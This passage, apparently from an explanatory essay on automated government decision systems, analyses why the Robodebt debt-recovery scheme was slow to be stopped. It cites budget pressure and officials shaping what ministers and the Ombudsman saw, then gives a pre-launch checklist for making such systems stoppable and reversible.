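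Money probably contributed to the delay. The Cabinet committee had approved Robodebt as a budget measure, and Murphy notes that it was forecast to recover very large sums. Stopping it would have left ministers with a budget gap to explain. The bill for reversing it also grew by an average of about A$14 million a month, counting only the money the government would have to repay. Officials therefore had a financial motive to continue, although this does not prove that it was the deciding factor.

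The evidence is stronger that concealment delayed correction. Ministers approved the scheme without learning of the legal problem, and the Ombudsman's favourable conclusion helped the scheme to resume. The ministers and the Ombudsman both relied on officials with an interest in the scheme to tell them what was wrong with it. Outside investigation offers little protection if the operator decides what the investigator sees.

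A win at the tribunal also cleared only the debt of the person who appealed, while the agency kept using the same method to raise debts against everybody else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency bring significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish important decisions at this first level of appeal. Either change would make it harder for an operator to treat 29 defeats as unrelated cases.

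Systems that learn from their own results have a further problem, because the old decisions remain in the data after the rule changes. In the simple patrol model, it took hundreds of new records to dilute them, even after the officer began choosing districts at random. An operator can speed this up by giving the old records less weight or deleting them from the training data, but should keep a separate copy because people the system wronged may need those records to reopen their cases.

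### Checks before launch

Before a system penalises anyone, an assessor can learn a lot about whether its effects can be reversed. Several of the royal commission's 57 recommendations are useful as tests, and the assessor can answer other questions more reliably with a trial run than by relying on the operator's assurances.

- **Who can stop the system, and who can restart it?** The department that ran Robodebt paused it and then resumed it. It would be safer to require approval from somebody outside the operator before a restart, and to give that person direct access to the operator's legal advice.
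- **How long does stopping take?** The operator should practise a shutdown and measure the time until the last penalty goes out. Letters may already be in the post and debt collectors may already have people's files, so switching off the software is only the first step.
- **What would make the operator stop?** It should name a threshold in advance, such as a certain number of tribunal defeats over the same issue. A limit of ten would have stopped Robodebt by May 2017, two and a half years before it ended.
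- **Is the method lawful?** The royal commission recommended that officials attach any legal advice on whether a scheme needs new legislation when they send the proposal to ministers. An assessor should ask for the advice itself, including drafts, and not a summary by the people who want the scheme.
- **Can outsiders examine the rules?** The commission also recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them.
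- **Does collection wait for the appeal?** It recommended that the agency normally not begin or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it. This leaves less money to refund later and gives the operator a reason to deal with appeals promptly.
- **Can the operator reopen old decisions?** The assessor can take 200 decisions from a pilot, change one part of the rule, and ask for a list of the results that would differ. If the operator cannot produce the list, or can no longer contact the people on it, it will not be able to correct a real error either.
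- **Is there money for refunds?** If the budget already counts on the penalties, the operator should set some of them aside until people have had time to appeal. It will otherwise have to find the refunds from money that the government has spent.
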